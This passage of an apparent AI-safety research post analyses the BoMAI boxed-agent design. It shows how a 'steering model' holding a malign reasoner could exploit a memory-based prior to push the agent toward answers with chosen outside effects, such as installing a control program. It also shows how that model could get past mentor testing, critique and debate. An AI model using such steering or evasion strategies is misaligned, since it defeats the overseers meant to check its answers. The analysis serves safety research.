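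The theorems don't cover the answers that would make BoMAI more useful than a person. Cohen and colleagues expect its performance to be vastly superhuman, because they doubt that people learn nearly everything their observations could teach them. Given enough data about cancer, for example, it might propose research that no mentor would think of. But nothing guarantees that the MAP model correctly predicts the reward for such a proposal unless BoMAI makes it.

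### Cohen's reply

The 2019 design relied on what Cohen called the Useless Computation Assumption, that simulating an action's outside consequences early is wasted work. The commenter thought this assumption was supposed to exclude the steering model, but noticed that the model could also save time by outputting 0 immediately for any action that doesn't suit its goals, while the true model has to compute how the operator would respond.

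Cohen replied that the design counted only on-policy computation. If BoMAI never recommends running the machines at night, a model gains nothing from having a quick way to predict the operator's response.

He also pointed out that the commenter had described a set of models, one for each way of choosing the favoured action. The assumption excludes any model that chooses the action for its effects outside the room, because that model has to compute those effects, and the other models are benign. For instance, a model that favoured the longest answer might reduce BoMAI's reward, but it wouldn't choose answers for their effects outside the room.

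The commenter also doubted that any of the theoretical arguments prohibited the model, because its false reports of 0 don't depend on anything that BoMAI's actions cause outside. The commenter suggested that Cohen was thinking about models that give BoMAI bad incentives, whereas this model had malicious goals of its own and was manipulating BoMAI. The commenter later withdrew the doubt and accepted that the harmful versions would have to simulate outside events.

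In the steering model, nothing outside the room affects the reward, so an agent that plans with it has no incentive to influence the outside world. BoMAI could therefore count as unambitious even if every answer it gave served the goals of a reasoner inside the model. Similarly, a traveller who only wants the cheapest flight doesn't care which city they visit, but someone who controls the list of prices can decide where they go.

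### The true model with some rules removed

Cohen's reply was about a penalty on computing time, and it doesn't apply to a penalty on memory. The argument from here on uses the published definitions but doesn't come from the thread or the papers.

A steering model can be exactly as large as the true model. The smallest machine that runs the true model has a rule for every combination of internal state and symbols under its heads, and one of those symbols is BoMAI's current action. Replacing every rule that applies to "run the machines at night" with a rule that does nothing turns this machine into a steering model. If BoMAI gave that answer, the machine would stop advancing, and the design sets the rewards to 0 in that case. The machine works as before for the other three answers, so its rewards are those of the steering model in the table.

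The altered machine has the same number of states and cells as the original. The 2021 prior depends only on these two counts, so it assigns both models the same weight for any value of β.

This is a problem for the Space Requirements Assumption, which states that every sufficiently accurate non-benign model needs more memory than the true one. If only natural features of the world count, the altered model is non-benign, because "the operator's reward, except that one answer gets 0" is not a natural feature, and the assumption is false. Even a harmless alteration then makes it false, such as removing the rules for a page of random letters that nobody ever sends and that the operator would reward with 0.1. If contrived features also count, the altered model is benign, and the theorem allows BoMAI to plan with it.

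The effect of a tie depends on how BoMAI breaks it, which the papers leave open. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers and nobody has yet given 990 of them. A designer could remove the rules for any combination of those 990, which gives 2⁹⁹⁰ machines of equal weight. About half of them still have the rules for running the machines at night, so if BoMAI picks one at random for each episode, it would soon give that answer, receive 0.9, and eliminate every machine that lacks those rules. But if it always picks the machine that comes first on some list, it might never give that answer.

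The No Grue assumption, which the memory version no longer includes, would probably have broken the tie in favour of the true model.

### Saving memory by ignoring answers

A steering model might even need less memory than the true model. The true model must predict correctly under every sequence of actions, so it has to carry into the episode everything about the operator that any answer could reveal. Suppose 200 of the true model's 1,200 cells store the operator's knowledge of chess, which affects what the operator types only if BoMAI mentions chess. A model that outputs 0 whenever BoMAI mentions chess can leave out those 200 cells.

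Under the time penalty, Cohen could answer that such neglect saved no time, because a program doesn't spend steps on conversations that never happen. But the true model needs a tape long enough for every possible conversation, and the memory penalty applies to the whole tape even if nobody ever mentions chess.

The memory version also lets a model choose an action for its outside effects without simulating those effects during the episode. Between episodes, when memory is free, a malign reasoner could work out what the operator will want to know and the effects of each possible answer over the following years, then carry only its choice into the episode. If the machine's rules sort all possible answers into 1,024 groups, the reasoner can pick a group in which the answer with the highest reward also has the effects it wants, and record that group in ten cells. The model then reports 0 for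 answers in the other groups, except those the mentor might give. If random events during the episode could change what the operator asks, the reasoner might need to record several choices.

Consider three models, again with invented numbers. The neglectful model ignores chess but is otherwise honest.

| Model | Cells for the room | Cells for the reasoner's choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
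| Neglectful model | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Steering model | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

At 1,007 bits per cell, the memory penalty puts the steering model 191,330 bits ahead of the true model, and a smaller β would increase that lead. The lemma about memory doesn't prevent this, because it excludes only models larger than the true one.

However, the penalty also puts the neglectful model 10,070 bits ahead of the steering model. If BoMAI plans with the neglectful model, BoMAI recommends running the machines at night, and the reward of 0.9 rules out the steering model. The memory penalty therefore gives some protection, but through a smaller harmless rival rather than the true model.

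That protection depends on the reasoner's choice taking up ten extra cells, which it might not do in an episode with a single answer. The machine could keep the choice in its scratch space, compare it with BoMAI's answer, and erase it before simulating the operator's response. The steering model would then need 1,000 cells, the same as the neglectful one, and the model with fewer states would have the larger prior. In a longer episode, the choice has to stay on the tape until BoMAI gives the answer it concerns, so it is more likely to need its own cells.

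A model could also ignore much more than chess. One that covered only the mentor's answers might need very little memory, and BoMAI would then never do better than the mentor's best answer. Nobody has calculated how much memory an accurate model of an operator could save by ignoring unlikely conversations, or whether a steering model could use less memory to make its choice than a harmless model would need to do without one.

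### Is a steering model benign?

A benign model's rewards can't depend on outside events that the current episode causes. The steering model's rewards depend on BoMAI's answer, on the operator, and on a choice that the reasoner made before the episode began. The reasoner based that choice on a forecast of what the answer would cause, but an event doesn't cause an earlier forecast of itself. If the definition allows the feature "the operator's reward for permitted answers, and 0 for the rest", the steering model is benign.

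In the thread, Cohen treated a choice based on outside effects as if it made the reward depend on those effects. This may not have mattered much under the time penalty, because the forecast took computing time. When the forecast adds no penalty, the difference between an event and a forecast of it determines whether the theorem offers any protection.

A stricter definition could require a benign model to output the operator's actual reward for every action. The steering model would then be non-benign, but so would the neglectful model and every machine with some of its rules removed. The Space Requirements Assumption would be false under this definition, because the theorem needs every non-benign model to use more memory than the true model, and not all of these do.

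Another approach would be to look at what a model's errors depend on. A definition could require that changing something outside before the episode, such as which computers have weak security, never affect how the model ranks BoMAI's answers, as long as the room and the operator stay exactly the same. The neglectful model would pass, and the reasoner's model would usually fail, because the reasoner chooses answers according to what they would achieve outside. But to make the change, someone would have to find where the program represents the outside world, which may not be possible. The machine that merely lacks the rules for running the machines at night would also pass, since those missing rules don't depend on anything outside.

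### How far a model can steer

A steering model can only make BoMAI give its favoured answer if that answer really earns at least as much as the best answer the mentor sometimes gives. If the mentor suggests lights 70% of the time and insulation 30% of the time, the mentor earns 0.63 on average, but the favoured answer has to earn at least 0.70, because BoMAI could earn that by recommending insulation. If the model overstated the favoured answer's reward, BoMAI would give that answer, and the operator's reward would count against the model.

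A better mentor therefore leaves less room for steering, and so does a cautious operator. If the operator gave only 0.2 to any answer that involved installing unfamiliar software, the model couldn't steer the agent towards the control program. But operators can mark an answer down only for dangers they notice. When answers are long texts, an enormous number of them may also earn as much as the mentor's best, and their effects on the outside world could differ greatly.

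The model also has to predict correctly when the mentor acts. If the mentor suggested running the machines at night even once, the resulting reward of 0.9 would rule out the model in the table, which gave that reward zero probability. But ignoring constant factors, the square-root limit allows the mentor only about 1,000 of the first million episodes. A suggestion the mentor makes once in 1,000 tries would therefore come up about once in those million episodes, which would take 114 years at one episode an hour.

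A less confident steering model could survive many such tests. Suppose it assigns an 83% chance to earning 0.9 from running the machines at night and a 17% chance to earning 0. The expected reward is 0.747, just below the control program's 0.75, so BoMAI still recommends the program. Each time the mentor tries the better answer and receives 0.9, the model's lead shrinks by only about 0.27 bits, so a lead of 100 bits would last for about 370 tests. The convergence theorem ensures that the error eventually disappears if the mentor keeps a fixed chance of giving that answer, but it doesn't bound how long this takes.

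### Testing the answers BoMAI avoids

A designer could choose the tests deliberately. Before each episode, a program could compare the MAP model with the next most probable models and show the mentor the answers on which they disagree most. The mentor could refuse to try anything that looked dangerous. In the factory example, a comparison with the true model would immediately pick out running the machines at night. But this works only if at least one of the compared models is accurate about the neglected answer. If the memory penalty favours neglect, the true model may be far down the list, and the leading models may all predict 0 for the same answers.

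BoMAI could instead be optimistic and plan with whichever of the leading models predicts the most reward. The true model predicts 0.90 and the steering model 0.75, so BoMAI would plan with the true model and try the better answer. But an optimistic BoMAI would also favour the stored-reward model, which predicts more reward for a manipulative answer than the true model does for a helpful one. It would then try the manipulative answer, which the memory penalty was supposed to prevent.

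Cohen and colleagues suggest a way to deal with convincing but wrong answers. After BoMAI makes a proposal, a team of operators uses the next episode to ask it for the best argument that the proposal will fail. The team gets better at judging proposals each time, and Cohen and colleagues consider this trial and error safe because BoMAI is unambitious. They also describe a version in which two agents debate a question inside the sealed room.

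A steering model could interfere with both. It could output a reward of 0 for the argument that exposes the control program, as long as the mentor would never make that argument and some other argument earns enough. Two debaters with the same prior and similar experience might also plan with similar steering models, and would then overlook the same points. Human critics who work without BoMAI's help don't have this weakness. If they found the flaw, the operator could give the control program a low reward, and the steering model would have to steer toward something else or start making false predictions.

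Penalizing computation between episodes would count against a reasoner that searches for a favoured answer, but it would also count against the true model, which uses that time to simulate the rest of the world. It would make no difference to the machine that lacks the rules for one answer, because that machine does no extra computation.
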